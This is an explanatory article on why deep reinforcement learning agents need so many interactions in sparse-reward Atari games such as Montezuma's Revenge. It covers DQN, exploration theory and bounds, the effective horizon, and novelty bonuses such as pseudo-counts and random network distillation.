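# Sample efficiency in reinforcement learning on Atari: why sparse-reward games need so many interactions

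## How an agent learns an Atari game, and how its experience is counted

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent observes its environment, chooses an action, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward later. Much of the research uses games for the Atari 2600, a home console first sold in 1977. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) gives three reasons for using these games: they vary widely, they are hard enough to interest people, and an independent party designed them, so researchers could not tailor them to their own methods.

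Agents now outscore skilled people on many Atari games, but they usually need far more play to do so. Sample efficiency is how well an agent performs after a given amount of experience, and a lack of it is still a practical obstacle. *LLM-assisted Semantic Option Discovery for Facilitating Adaptive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) lists low data efficiency among the three main problems that hold reinforcement learning back in applications. Sample efficiency is lowest in games where points are rare, and the standard example is Montezuma's Revenge, a 1984 platform game.

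### The first room of Montezuma's Revenge

The player guides an explorer called Panama Joe through the rooms of an underground pyramid. Joe starts near the top of the first room, and the first thing worth points is a key. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) lists the moves needed to get it: climb down a ladder, jump onto a pole, jump onto a raised platform, climb down another ladder, walk left, jump to avoid an enemy, climb one more ladder and take the key. The key earns 100 points. Joe must then go back almost to where he started. *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay* (2016) explains that the key will open either of two doors there. Opening one earns another 300 points, and nothing else in the room scores.

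The route to the key takes about 70 decisions, according to Lintunen and Machado (2026) in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*. At the usual rate of 15 decisions a second, that is less than five seconds of play for a competent player. Successful demonstrations differ little from one another, according to *Reinforcement Learning via Reasoning from Demonstration* (2020), because the player always has to go down to the key and back up to the door by roughly the same path. Joe loses a life if he falls too far or runs into a skull that patrols the floor.

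An agent that presses buttons at random does none of this. Its left and right moves soon cancel out, so Joe jitters around his starting platform, and when he leaves it he tends to fall or run into the skull. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) point out in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* that learning agents often fail to find even one positive reward in games like this one. An attempt earns zero reward whether Joe dies at the first ladder or one jump short of the key.

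### The decision problem, and one update with numbers

Researchers model a game like this as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule p(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of arriving in state s′ after taking action a in state s, and a reward function r(s, a, s′). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. The agent's policy, π(a | s), is its rule for choosing an action from what it observes.

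The quantity the agent tries to maximise is the return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counted for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount γ is a number between 0 and 1, commonly 0.99 on Atari. At 0.99, a reward on the seventieth action counts for 0.99⁶⁹, or about half, of its full value, and one 500 actions away counts for less than 1 per cent. The game's own score is not discounted, but agents still train on the discounted sum because, as Machado and colleagues note, they score better that way in practice.

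The action value Q(s, a) is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. An agent that knew the best achievable action values would need nothing else, since it could pick the action with the highest value in every state. Q-learning estimates these values from experience. After each action the agent compares its old estimate with a slightly better informed one, made up of the reward it has just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the new state, and moves the old estimate part of the way:

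Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here α is the learning rate, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the new state. Suppose α is 0.1, γ is 0.99, every value starts at zero and the key counts as a reward of 1. Joe stands on the ladder just below the key and the agent chooses "up". The bracket comes to 1 + 0.99 × 0 − 0 = 1, so the value of "up" in that state rises from 0 to 0.1. On the next successful trip, the agent also updates the value of the step before. That step brings no reward, but it leads to a state whose best action now has a value of 0.1, so its own value becomes 0.1 × (0 + 0.99 × 0.1 − 0) = 0.0099.

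All earlier steps on the route still have a value of zero. If the agent updates each step once, in the order of play, the value of the key spreads back by one step per successful trip, so it takes about 70 trips before the first choice in the room has a nonzero value. On a trip that never reaches the key, every update is 0.1 × (0 + 0.99 × 0 − 0), which is zero. Working out which earlier actions led to a later reward is called credit assignment, and it can't begin until the agent has received a reward.

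### The deep Q-network

An Atari agent can't use a table of values for every state. The console has 1,024 bits of working memory, so a game could have up to 2¹⁰²⁴ states, and the agent sees only the screen. The deep Q-network, or DQN, replaces the table with a neural network that estimates action values from pixels. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) introduced an earlier version, and DeepMind published the full version in *Nature* in February 2015. Four parts of the DQN matter here.

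The network takes the last four screen images as input, since a single image does not show which way things are moving. Three convolutional layers, which detect local visual patterns, feed a fully connected layer. The network then outputs one value for each joystick action. Training reduces the square of the bracketed error in the Q-learning formula. DQN keeps only the sign of each reward, so a key worth 100 points and a door worth 300 both count as 1.

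The replay buffer stores recent transitions, each consisting of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. The network trains on random samples from this buffer rather than on events in order. The usual reason is that successive moments of play are too similar to be good training data (*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, 2026). Replay also lets the agent learn from the same moment more than once. Kumaran and Hassabis (2015) report in *From Pixels to Actions* that performance deteriorated severely when DeepMind's researchers switched replay off.

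The target network is a frozen copy of the main network that the agent updates only occasionally. It supplies the value of the next state. Without it, each update to the main network would also shift the target that the main network is trained to match.

DQN explores with an ε-greedy policy. With probability ε the agent takes a random action, and otherwise it takes the action it estimates to be best. Machado and colleagues, who later reran DQN on 60 games, lowered ε from 1 to 0.01 over the first million frames, after which one decision in a hundred was random. A single random move rarely takes Joe anywhere new, because the agent goes back to its old policy on the next move. Before the first reward, that policy depends on little more than the network's random initial weights.

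A second difficulty with rare rewards is that an agent can find one and still learn very little from it, because it seldom replays that transition. In the standard settings, the replay buffer holds a million transitions, and the agent draws 32 of them for each update, with one update every four steps. If the agent picks up the key once, that transition appears in roughly one update out of 31,000, or about eight times in all before newer experience pushes it out of the buffer.

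Policy-gradient methods, the other main family, use a network that outputs the probability of each action directly, instead of choosing the action with the highest value. After a stretch of play, the agent raises the probability of actions that led to a better return than expected and lowers the probability of the others. Many of these methods, including the widely used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), train on fresh experience and soon discard it. They do no better in the first room, because when every return is zero, no action looks better than another.

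### The Arcade Learning Environment and its units

Almost all of this work runs on the Arcade Learning Environment, a platform released in 2013 that connects agents to an Atari emulator. The agent receives screen images and the score, and sends back one of up to 18 joystick actions. It gets no instructions and isn't supposed to use any knowledge specific to the game.

With frame skip, the emulator repeats each action the agent chooses for a fixed number of frames (screen images), usually four, which makes learning easier and the program faster. A frame lasts a sixtieth of a second, so with a skip of four, one step, meaning one decision by the agent, lasts a fifteenth of a second. *Gotta Learn Fast* (2018), a benchmark based on the Sonic the Hedgehog games, uses the same convention. Papers report experience sometimes in steps and sometimes in frames, and a reader who confuses the two will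 be wrong by a factor of four.

| Amount of experience | Steps | Frames | Game time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One decision | 1 | 4 | 1/15 second |
| Route to the first key | about 70 | about 280 | just under 5 seconds |
| Atari 100k benchmark, per game | 100,000 | 400,000 | 111 minutes |
| Customary long training run | 50 million | 200 million | about 39 days |

The long run is 500 times as long as the short one. Its length became customary because later researchers wanted to compare their agents with the 2015 DQN. Because some experiments don't use a skip of four, Machado and colleagues recommend counting every frame, including the skipped ones. They used a skip of five, which turns 200 million frames into 40 million decisions. An emulator can run much faster than a real console, so game time can differ from clock time.

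Originally, every game on the platform began in exactly the same state, and the same sequence of actions always led to the same result, so an agent could score well by memorising button presses without using the screen. Machado and colleagues demonstrated this with an algorithm they call the Brute, which does little more than store and repeat the best sequence it has found. They then introduced sticky actions, which make the emulator repeat the agent's previous action instead of the new one with probability 0.25. After 50 million frames of the game Asterix, the Brute averaged 6,909 points without sticky actions and 308 with them. DQN, which chooses its actions based on the screen, averaged 3,501 without them and 3,123 with them. Sticky actions are now a common test setting, though not a universal one, and a score obtained without them may partly reflect memorisation.

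### What sample efficiency leaves out

To compare sample efficiency, researchers give agents the same number of steps in the real environment, regardless of how much computation each agent uses. Compute efficiency concerns processor time. An agent that trains ten times as often on the same stored play may need fewer steps but much more computation. Running many copies of a game in parallel, as Burda and colleagues did with 128, makes training finish sooner but does not reduce the number of steps.

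An agent's final score doesn't show how its performance changed during training. Machado and colleagues compared DQN with Sarsa(λ), an older kind of agent that used hand-designed visual features. At 10 million frames, DQN was ahead in fewer than a fifth of the games, but by 100 million frames the two were about level. Because a comparison at a single point would have missed this change, they propose reporting scores at several points during training.

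Sparse, delayed and deceptive rewards can each make a game slow to learn. A sparse reward is zero after almost every action, as in Montezuma's Revenge. A delayed reward arrives long after the actions that earned it. In Skiing, a downhill slalom, the penalty for missed gates comes only at the end of the run, and the agent has to work out which of several hundred moves caused it. A deceptive reward favors behavior that keeps the agent from scoring well in the long run. In the jungle game Pitfall!, random exploration is more likely to lose points than to gain them, and Machado and colleagues observe that many simpler agents learn to stand still. This avoids losing points in the short run but prevents the agent from ever finding treasure. As of October 2026, Lintunen and Machado knew of no agent trained on a single stream of play that had finished Pitfall! with a score above zero. The human reference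 score is 6,464.

Researchers call a game a hard-exploration game when random or nearly random play almost never reaches a reward. The usual list, which Burda and colleagues repeat, is Freeway, Gravitar, Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall!, Private Eye, Solaris and Venture. These games are not equally hard. DQN, for example, learns Freeway, where the player walks a chicken across a busy road, to about human level. The difficulty seems to depend on how long and how exact a sequence of actions the agent must find by chance to reach its first reward, and in Freeway that sequence is mostly pushing up.

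### Scores on a common scale

Points in one game mean nothing in another, so researchers convert them to a human-normalised score:

(agent's score − random score) ÷ (human score − random score)

A normalised score of 0 matches random play, and a score of 1 matches a human reference player. For Pong, Lintunen and Machado report scores of −20.7 for random play, 14.6 for the human reference and 17.2 for DQN, so DQN's normalised score is (17.2 + 20.7) ÷ (14.6 + 20.7), or 1.07. An agent that plays worse than random gets a negative score. Lintunen and Machado's own agent, Wayfarer, scores about −0.99 in Skiing.

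A normalised score of 1 does not mean that the agent learned as fast as a person, because the formula does not include the amount of practice. The score also depends on whether one takes the median or the mean of repeated runs. On Montezuma's Revenge, the median of Wayfarer's five runs is 5,108 points against a human reference of 4,753, which gives a normalised score of 1.07. The mean of the same runs gives 0.88, which is below the human level.

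### Breakout and Montezuma's Revenge in 2015

DeepMind tested DQN on 49 games with the same network design and settings. According to Kumaran and Hassabis, DQN beat the earlier machine-learning methods on 43 of them and reached over 75 per cent of a professional human tester's level on more than half. The showpiece was Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. DQN learned to dig a tunnel through one end of the wall so that the ball would bounce behind it and clear the bricks from the back.

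On Montezuma's Revenge the same program scored zero after 200 million frames. Machado and colleagues repeated the experiment five times with sticky actions and also got an average of 0.0. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) used the console's memory to track Joe's position during training and found that an ordinary DQN agent had seen two of the 24 rooms after 50 million frames. DQN plainly learned Breakout, but its success there is somewhat less solid than it looked at the time. In the rerun by Machado and colleagues, its average score fell from 75 points at 50 million frames to 35 at 200 million.

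Part of the difference comes from how often random play earns a reward. In Breakout, a paddle that moves at random sometimes hits the ball, and each brick scores, so the agent has rewards to learn from within seconds. Random play in Montezuma's Revenge rarely reaches the key, but that cannot fully explain DQN's score of zero. Learning curves published by Machado and colleagues show that DQN occasionally received a reward there but failed to build on it. Sarsa(λ), which explored by the same ε-greedy rule, averaged 574 points after 200 million frames, though its 24 runs varied enormously. One plausible reason is that Sarsa(λ) passes credit back over many steps at once, while DQN passes it back one step at a time. DQN seems to have had two separate problems, finding the key and learning from it.

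Wayfarer's scores show that an agent can now score above zero in this game. Each run took 200 million frames, or about 39 days of continuous play, even though the first reward is less than five seconds from the start.

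## What theory proves about finding a rare reward

Theorists separate discovery, the play an agent needs before it sees any reward, from credit assignment, the learning from that reward afterward. An agent can discover a reward only by playing, but it can do much of the credit assignment through computation, by going over a stored success many times.

### A chain of choices with one reward

Suppose a game consists of N choices in a row, each between two actions. One action leads to the next choice, and the other leads to a dead end, where the agent waits until the attempt is over. The only reward is one point, which the agent receives after the last correct choice.

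An agent that chooses at random gets through a chain of N choices with probability 2⁻ᴺ, so it needs 2ᴺ attempts on average. With 20 choices that is 1,048,576 attempts. At 20 steps per attempt and 15 steps per second, the agent needs an average of 16 days of continuous play to find a sequence that lasts 1.3 seconds, and the chance that it has found nothing by then is 37 per cent. Each extra choice doubles the average number of attempts, and with 30 choices the average wait is 68 years. The usual training run of 50 million steps is more than twice the average wait for a 20-choice chain, but only about a seventeenth of the wait for a 25-choice chain.

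Montezuma's Revenge only partly resembles such a chain, because a great many action sequences reach the key. The route takes about 70 decisions among up to 18 actions, which gives roughly 10⁸⁸ possible sequences. That number greatly overstates the difficulty, since the player's character can pause on a ladder and then carry on, and several joystick actions often have the same effect. DQN did occasionally find a reward by chance.

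ε-greedy exploration does not shorten the wait. Jin, Bubeck and colleagues (2018), in *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?*, analyse a similar chain, which theorists call a combination lock. An episode, meaning one attempt at the game, lasts H steps, and the agent must choose correctly among A actions for the first H/2 of them. If all values start at zero, they stay there until the first success, so the "greedy" part of ε-greedy has nothing to work with and the agent needs on the order of A^(H/2) episodes.

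ε-greedy exploration can even do worse than random play. An agent that breaks ties at random plays at random. But suppose the agent has a fixed, arbitrary preference at each of the 20 choices, as it might from a network's initial weights, and half of these preferences are wrong. With ε at 0.1, it goes against its preference with probability 0.05 at each choice. To reach the reward, it must do so at exactly the ten choices where its preference is wrong. The probability of this is 0.05¹⁰ × 0.95¹⁰, or about once in 17 trillion attempts. In practice a network's preferences change during training, so the real figure is probably less extreme.

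### Optimism about the untried

An agent can search the chain much faster if it assumes that untried actions are good. R-MAX is one of the simplest algorithms that does this. The agent keeps a table of what each action did in each state and fills every blank with the highest reward the game can give. It then plans the best route through this partly imaginary game. If the route passes through a blank, the agent finds out what really happens there. Otherwise, the route is already the best one in the real game.

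On the 20-choice chain, the agent might begin with a wrong action and land in the dead end. Once it has tried both actions there and received nothing, it has no reason to return. On the next attempt it takes the other action at the first choice and tries something new at the second. Until the agent has found the best policy, every attempt includes at least one action it hasn't tried before in that state, so in a game without randomness it needs at most S × A attempts, where S is the number of states. *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) proves this limit. The chain has 20 choice points and one dead end, so the limit is 21 × 2 = 42 attempts, or 840 steps, which is under a minute of play.

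The same paper also proves that for any algorithm, there is some deterministic game in which it needs about H × A^H / 2 steps. This is consistent with the limit of S × A attempts because every sequence of actions in the hard game leads to a different state, so S, and therefore the limit, grows exponentially with H. On the chain, all the wrong turns lead to the same dead end, and an agent that recognises it has to search it only once.

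When actions have random outcomes, a single try is not enough, and the agent needs to count its visits. Jin and colleagues add such a count to ordinary Q-learning. All values start at H, the most an episode could pay if each step pays at most 1. The agent always takes the action with the highest value, and after its t-th visit to a state and action it makes the update

Q(s, a) ← (1 − αₜ) Q(s, a) + αₜ [ r + V(s′) + bₜ ],  with bₜ = c √(H³ι / t)

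Here V(s′) is the highest value available in the next state, capped at H, c is a constant and ι is a logarithmic term. The table has a separate entry for each step of the episode. The bonus bₜ is inversely proportional to the square root of the visit count, so after 100 visits it is a tenth of its size after the first. An action the agent has rarely tried therefore gets a higher value than the evidence supports, and this extra value passes back to earlier states just as a real reward would.

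Theorists measure the result as regret. In each episode, this is the expected reward of the best policy minus that of the policy the agent used, and the total adds up all episodes. Jin and colleagues prove these limits, leaving out constants and logarithms:

- With the bonus above, regret is at most √(H⁴SAT), where T is the total number of steps over all episodes.
- With a more elaborate bonus that uses the observed variance, it is at most √(H³SAT) once T is large.
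- No algorithm can guarantee less than √(H²SAT) on every game.

Optimistic Q-learning's regret therefore grows as slowly with S, A and T as any algorithm's can, but it exceeds the best possible regret by a factor of H or √H. Because total regret grows with the square root of T, the average regret per episode halves each time the agent plays four times as long. For ε-greedy Q-learning on the combination lock, by contrast, total regret grows in proportion to T until T reaches about A^(H/2).

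Regret can also be used to estimate how many episodes an agent needs to learn a good policy. *Provably Efficient Q-Learning with Low Switching Cost* (2019) divides total regret by the number of episodes for a closely related algorithm, and shows that about H⁵SA/δ² episodes are enough to find a policy within δ of the best one.

A polynomial bound can still be large. Since the table already separates the steps, the chain needs only two states, on the route and off it. For 20 choices and a δ of 0.5, the formula gives 20⁵ × 2 × 2 / 0.25, or 51 million episodes, which is more than the million attempts random play needs. For 40 choices it gives 1.6 billion, against 1.1 trillion for random play. The guarantee covers any game of that size, including very noisy ones, and an optimistic agent would normally need far fewer episodes on this one. The guarantee is useful because the number of episodes grows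 much more slowly than under random play as the chain gets longer.

### Why a count of states does not fit a screen

All of these limits contain S, which could be as large as 2¹⁰²⁴ for an Atari game. The simpler regret limit, √(H⁴SAT), is smaller than the trivial limit of T only when T exceeds H⁴SA. If S is that large, no feasible amount of play would make the limit informative.

An agent can reach only a small part of that space, but the reachable part grows quickly. Laidlaw and colleagues enumerated every state an agent could reach in short versions of common test games. In Pong, they counted 255 states within 20 steps, 125,000 within 50 and 35 million within 100, although each step lasted half a second.

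An agent that learns from pixels may almost never see exactly the same screen twice. A moving skull or a changed score makes a familiar room count as new, so every visit count stays near one and the bonus no longer distinguishes what the agent has explored from what it hasn't. The agent needs a way to tell which differences between screens matter, and the tabular proofs assume that it already has one.

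Recent theory has not removed this obstacle. *Auto-exploration for online reinforcement learning* (2025) improves on earlier bounds for agents that learn from the play of their current policy, but its bound for finite problems still includes the time needed to visit every state. The paper also considers agents that describe states by a few features. Other algorithms have guarantees with general function approximators such as neural networks, but they require optimisation or sampling that nobody knows how to do efficiently. According to *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2026), deep reinforcement learning relies instead on heuristics, such as novelty bonuses that imitate visit counts.

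### Carrying the value back

Once the agent has found the reward, one-step updates made in the order of play move the reward's value back only one state per successful trip, so covering the route to the key takes about 70 trips.

Replay changes this calculation but does not remove the problem. DQN draws each stored transition only about eight times, and a transition can pass value back only if it is drawn after the following one has received some value. A single successful trip would therefore carry value back about eight of the 70 steps on average before its transitions were overwritten. The frozen target network slows this further, since updates use new values only after the next refresh. Generalisation speeds it up, because neighbouring screens look alike and raising the value of one tends to raise the others.

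Multi-step targets speed up the transfer. Instead of one reward and an estimate, the agent uses several real rewards before it falls back on the estimate. With three steps, the target is

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³ max Q(s₃, a)

where s₃ is the state after three actions. Value now moves back three states per trip, so the 70-step route needs 24 trips instead of 70, and a ten-step target needs seven. The drawback is that the target includes whatever the agent did in between. If Joe chooses the right ladder and a random exploratory move throws him off it two steps later, the good choice gets the blame. A one-step target avoids this, because it uses the best action in the next state whatever Joe actually did.

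An agent can also avoid the wait by using more computation instead of more game steps. It can update a stored trip in reverse order, which carries value from the key back to the first choice in one pass. R-MAX gets the same effect by recalculating its whole plan after each attempt.

The learning rate also affects how many samples the agent needs. If the agent gives all its past updates equal weight, the early ones, made when the next state's value was still wrong, slow the estimate's improvement at every link. Jin and colleagues use a rate of (H + 1)/(H + t) for the t-th update, which gives most of the weight to roughly the latest 1/H of the updates. They consider this choice essential because earlier guarantees with equal weights required a number of samples exponential in H.

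Discounting sets a different limit. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth about 0.37 when it is 100 steps (7 seconds of play) away, and about 0.00004 when it is 1,000 steps (67 seconds) away. The agent chooses between actions by comparing their values, and the difference between those values is even smaller. If a wrong move delays Joe by just one step, then with the reward 100 steps away, the right move is worth 0.366 and the wrong one 0.362. At 1,000 steps, the two values differ by about 0.0000004, far less than the error one would expect in a neural network's estimates.

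Raising γ to 0.999 would bring the discounted value of the distant reward back up to 0.37, but discounting also makes learning more stable. When Laidlaw and colleagues removed it on MiniGrid, a set of small grid mazes, PPO and DQN both performed significantly worse, so they kept γ at 0.99 there. It is less clear that a long episode in itself requires many interactions. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes work on "horizon-free" learning, in which researchers assume that an episode's total reward is at most 1 and look for limits on regret that hardly grow with H. These limits are still for games with a manageable number of states.

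### When ε-greedy exploration is enough

Random exploration takes exponential time in the worst case, yet it succeeds in Breakout and dozens of other games. In *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, Dann, Mansour and colleagues (2022) try to explain this success by how near the next improvement is. An ε-greedy agent mostly sees states close to those its current policy visits, and it only needs to find a better policy from there, not the best one.

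They express this as the myopic exploration gap, α. For an agent's current policy in a game small enough for a table,

α = max [ (expected reward of another policy − expected reward of the current one) ÷ √c ]

The maximum runs over all other policies. The number c is the smallest number, at least 1, such that noisy play visits every state and action at least 1/c times as often as either of the two policies would. It is large when the agent's exploration rarely reaches the states and actions needed to compare them. So α is large when another policy is much better and c is small. The number of episodes that the agent spends on poor policies is at most proportional to H²/α² times a measure of how complicated the value functions are. Dann and colleagues also construct games in which this number is at least about S/α², so a better proof could not remove the dependence on α.

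Their example is a grid in which the agent must walk from start to goal in 13 moves, with no time for detours. With ε = 0.1 and four possible moves, a particular exploratory move has a probability of 0.025. If only the goal gives a reward, 1/α² is 4 × 40¹³, or about 3 × 10²¹. If there is also a small reward every three moves along the right path, the agent never has to change more than three moves to see an improvement, and 1/α² drops to at most 43 million. In a third version, the small rewards lead into the wrong corner. The agent collects them quickly but is then as badly off as with no small rewards, because every improvement again needs a long run of exploratory moves. Pitfall! has a similar trap, in which standing still is the nearest improvement.

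Favourable dynamics can also help. If actions barely affect which state comes next, the agent sees everything it needs whatever it does. If they have no effect at all, c is at most A/ε. The first room of Montezuma's Revenge is close to the opposite case, since one wrong move can kill Joe.

The guarantee depends on strong assumptions, including that the network can represent the right values and that each round of training finds the best fit. Laidlaw and colleagues also object that α can be tiny in easy games. They imagine a game with two long routes, one worth one point less than the other. The theory can't rule out that the agent settles on the worse route at some stage, and it would then have to change every action to do better. The limit then becomes exponential, even though looking one step ahead is enough to solve the game. There is also no straightforward way to calculate α for a real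 game, so they left it out of their tests.

### The effective horizon

Laidlaw and colleagues began by calculating how much each action is worth in 155 short deterministic games if the agent plays at random afterwards. In 104 of the games, always taking the action with the highest value was optimal. PPO found an optimal policy in 80 of those 104 games, but in only 15 of the other 51.

This suggested a very simple algorithm, Greedy Over Random Policy, or GORP. At the first step of the game, it goes through every possible sequence of k actions and plays each one m times, choosing at random after the k-th action. It averages the scores, fixes the first action of the best sequence and repeats the procedure from the next step. For an episode of H steps, the whole search takes

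H² × Aᵏ × m = H² × A^(k + log_A m) steps

The effective horizon is the smallest value of the exponent k + log_A m among combinations of k and m that find an optimal policy at least half the time. It is roughly the number of steps ahead the agent must search exhaustively, using random play to estimate what happens after that.

On a chain with a reward only at the end, random play almost never reaches the reward, so m has to be about A^(H−1) and the effective horizon is about as long as the episode. If every correct action earns a point, the right first move beats the wrong one by at least a point on average, and the effective horizon is close to 1. It stays close to 1 even if all the points are awarded at the end, because random play still scores more after a good first move. On this account, delay alone adds little to the number of interactions needed. A game needs many interactions when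 random play scores about the same after a good move as after a bad one.

Testing the measure required games whose every state could be listed. The test set had 67 short versions of Atari games, 55 levels from Procgen's computer-generated games, and 33 MiniGrid mazes. Episodes lasted 10 to 200 steps, and most Atari steps covered 30 frames. PPO and DQN each trained for up to five million steps per game. PPO learned to play optimally in 95 games and DQN in 117. The table compares several theoretical limits with the number of steps the algorithms needed. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that a limit puts the games in exactly the right order of difficulty. The typical error is the median factor by which a limit misses the true number of steps.

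| Limit based on | Rank correlation, PPO | Rank correlation, DQN | Typical error, PPO | Typical error, DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case over all games | 0.24 | 0.15 | 72 billion | 55 billion |
| Time for random play to try every action in every state | 0.35 | 0.27 | 6.3 million | 3.9 million |
| Steps of lookahead needed, ignoring later rewards | 0.69 | 0.58 | 110,000 | 80,000 |
| Optimism (S × A × H) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 20 | 31 |
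| Effective horizon | 0.81 | 0.74 | 31 | 67 |

The optimistic limit is about the right size but hardly predicts which games are hard, as expected, since PPO and DQN don't explore optimistically. The effective horizon ranks the games about as well as one algorithm's results predict the other's (the correlation between the two sets of results is 0.77).

The dataset includes a version of Montezuma's Revenge with 15 steps of 24 frames each, or six seconds of play, which is just long enough to earn a reward. It has 8,470 states. An optimistic agent that could recognise them would need at most 2.3 million steps, while the effective horizon gives a limit of 4.2 trillion. PPO and DQN did not succeed within their five million steps, nor did GORP within 100 million. In this game, the right action does have the highest value under random play, but the difference is so small that the calculation allows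 for about a billion random continuations per action. The 2.3 million and 4.2 trillion figures are both upper limits, so their ratio of nearly two million is only a rough guide to how much directed exploration could reduce the number of steps.

Freeway is on the hard-exploration list, but a short effective horizon can make it easy. In a 50-step version, which lasts 25 seconds, the effective horizon is about 8, and DQN found an optimal policy in 40,000 steps.

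The effective horizon covers only deterministic games, which excludes those with sticky actions, and nobody can calculate it for a full-length game. GORP can still be run on full-length games, and in a test on seven from Atari it beat both PPO and DQN in two and at least one of them in three more. The effective horizon also does not account for generalisation. In a 15-second version of Pong, it gives a limit of about 5 billion steps. GORP needed 84 million, but PPO and DQN each needed fewer than 150,000, probably because a network that has learned to hit the ball once can do it again in the next rally, while GORP learns every step separately.

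The two theories differ on reward shaping, the practice of adding small rewards for progress. In its standard form, the extra rewards cancel out over an episode, so the ranking of policies stays the same. Dann and colleagues show that α also stays the same, and they attribute the practical benefits of shaping to its interaction with the agent's initial values. The effective horizon, however, does change. In tests on shaped MiniGrid mazes, its predictions had a correlation of 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN with the actual change in the number of interactions needed, which is limited support.

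### From the hardest game to a particular one

The proof that every algorithm faces an exponential game uses a family of games with the same states and actions, which differ only in which one of the A^H action sequences earns the reward. Nothing the agent sees before the reward reveals which game it is in, so for any order in which it tries the sequences, some game in the family rewards one that it reaches only after exponentially many attempts. The theorem applies to the family as a whole and does not show that Montezuma's Revenge is one of the hard games. For the 15-step version, the worst-case figure of 5 × 10¹⁹ steps is about 20 trillion times the optimistic limit.

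The images in a real game also give clues about what to do. A player who expects to climb ladders and use keys does not treat all sequences as equally likely, and can rule out most of the family before the first move. The effective horizon can account for some of this prior knowledge, because GORP can follow any starting policy instead of playing randomly. Laidlaw and colleagues recalculated it for 82 games using policies learned from human play or from other levels, and it predicted fairly accurately how much PPO gained from starting with the same policies. However, they had to measure those policies game by game, and no theorem gives the value of such prior knowledge.

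## Long training runs with agents rewarded for novelty

An agent with no prior knowledge of ladders and keys can still search more systematically than random play if it earns a reward for reaching unfamiliar states. Researchers usually arrange this by training one policy on the sum

r = rᵉ + βrⁱ

Here rᵉ is the reward from the game's score, rⁱ is an intrinsic reward that the agent calculates for itself, and β is the weight on the intrinsic reward. The intrinsic reward serves the same purpose as the visit-count bonus in the tabular theory. The agent still starts every game in the first room and learns with an ordinary algorithm such as DQN or PPO, so the main design question is how to measure novelty when screens rarely repeat exactly.

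Burda and colleagues note that a random agent picks up the first key once every few hundred thousand steps and leaves the first room once every few million. It would therefore pick up the key roughly a hundred times in a run of 50 million steps. DQN failed to learn from such finds, but several other agents without a novelty bonus have averaged about 2,500 points in long runs, so the benefit of a bonus should be measured against that score rather than zero.

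### Pseudo-counts from a density model

*Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* uses a density model to estimate how often the agent has seen screens like the current one. The model gives each screen a probability based on the screens seen so far. DeepMind's researchers chose a simple model that shrinks the screen to 42 by 42 pixels in eight shades of grey and predicts each pixel from a few of its neighbours. A familiar room can therefore get a fairly high probability even when the skull is in a new position.

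Let ρ be the probability of a screen before the agent sees it, and ρ′ the probability after the model has trained on it once more. If the model simply counted, ρ would be N/n, for N sightings among n screens, and ρ′ would be (N + 1)/(n + 1). Solving these two equations for N gives the pseudo-count:

N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

If one more sighting raises the probability from 0.010 to 0.020, the pseudo-count is 0.010 × 0.980 ÷ 0.010, or about 1. If the probability rises only to 0.011, the pseudo-count is about 10, because one more sighting barely changes an estimate already based on many. The method needs a model that learns more slowly as it is trained on more data, as *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017) explains. At a constant learning rate, the pseudo-count would level off no matter how often the agent came back.

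The agent's bonus is 0.05 ÷ √(N̂ + 0.01), where N̂ is the estimated number of times it has seen the screen. The bonus is 0.5 for a completely new screen, about 0.05 after one sighting and 0.005 after a hundred. If collecting a key earns a reward of 1, as it does in DQN, the bonus for a new screen is half that.

The researchers first checked the pseudo-counts in Freeway, using a chicken that alternately waited and crossed the road. By the end, the chicken had been at its starting position about 140,000 times and at the top of the screen 1,285 times. The pseudo-counts were only a fraction of these numbers, but they were higher for the starting position than for the top and grew roughly in proportion to the real counts.

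On Montezuma's Revenge, the researchers trained five agents with sticky actions. After 50 million frames, the agent with the bonus had seen 15 of the 24 rooms and averaged 2,461 points, while the agent without it had seen two rooms. The average rose to 3,439 at 100 million frames, and one run consistently scored 6,600. To help with credit assignment, the agent's training target mixed the one-step estimate with the full return it collected. Without this mixture, the agent still explored far more than DQN, but its value estimates soon became unreliable and its performance fell.

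The learning algorithm also mattered. With a similar bonus, the policy-gradient method A3C averaged 1,127 points after 200 million frames, but only 143 when training treated each lost life as the end of a game.

### Random network distillation

Density models were hard to use with many copies of a game at once. Burda and colleagues, then mostly at OpenAI, replaced the density model with two neural networks, a method they called random network distillation (RND). The target network has random weights that never change, and it turns each screen into a list of numbers with no particular meaning. The predictor network trains on the screens the agent visits and tries to reproduce those numbers. The bonus is the squared error:

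rⁱ = ‖f̂(s′) − f(s′)‖²

where f is the target, f̂ the predictor and s′ the new screen. Suppose the target's output for a screen is (0.3, −1.2) and the predictor's is (0.1, −1.0). The bonus is 0.2² + 0.2², or 0.08. After more training on similar screens, the predictor might output (0.28, −1.18), and the bonus would drop to 0.0008.

A novelty bonus based on prediction error works only if the predictor's error stays high on screens unlike those it has trained on. To test this, the researchers trained a predictor on images of handwritten digits, mostly zeros with a varying number of examples of one other digit. Its error on new images of that digit fell as the number of training examples of it rose, much as a visit-count bonus shrinks with repeated visits.

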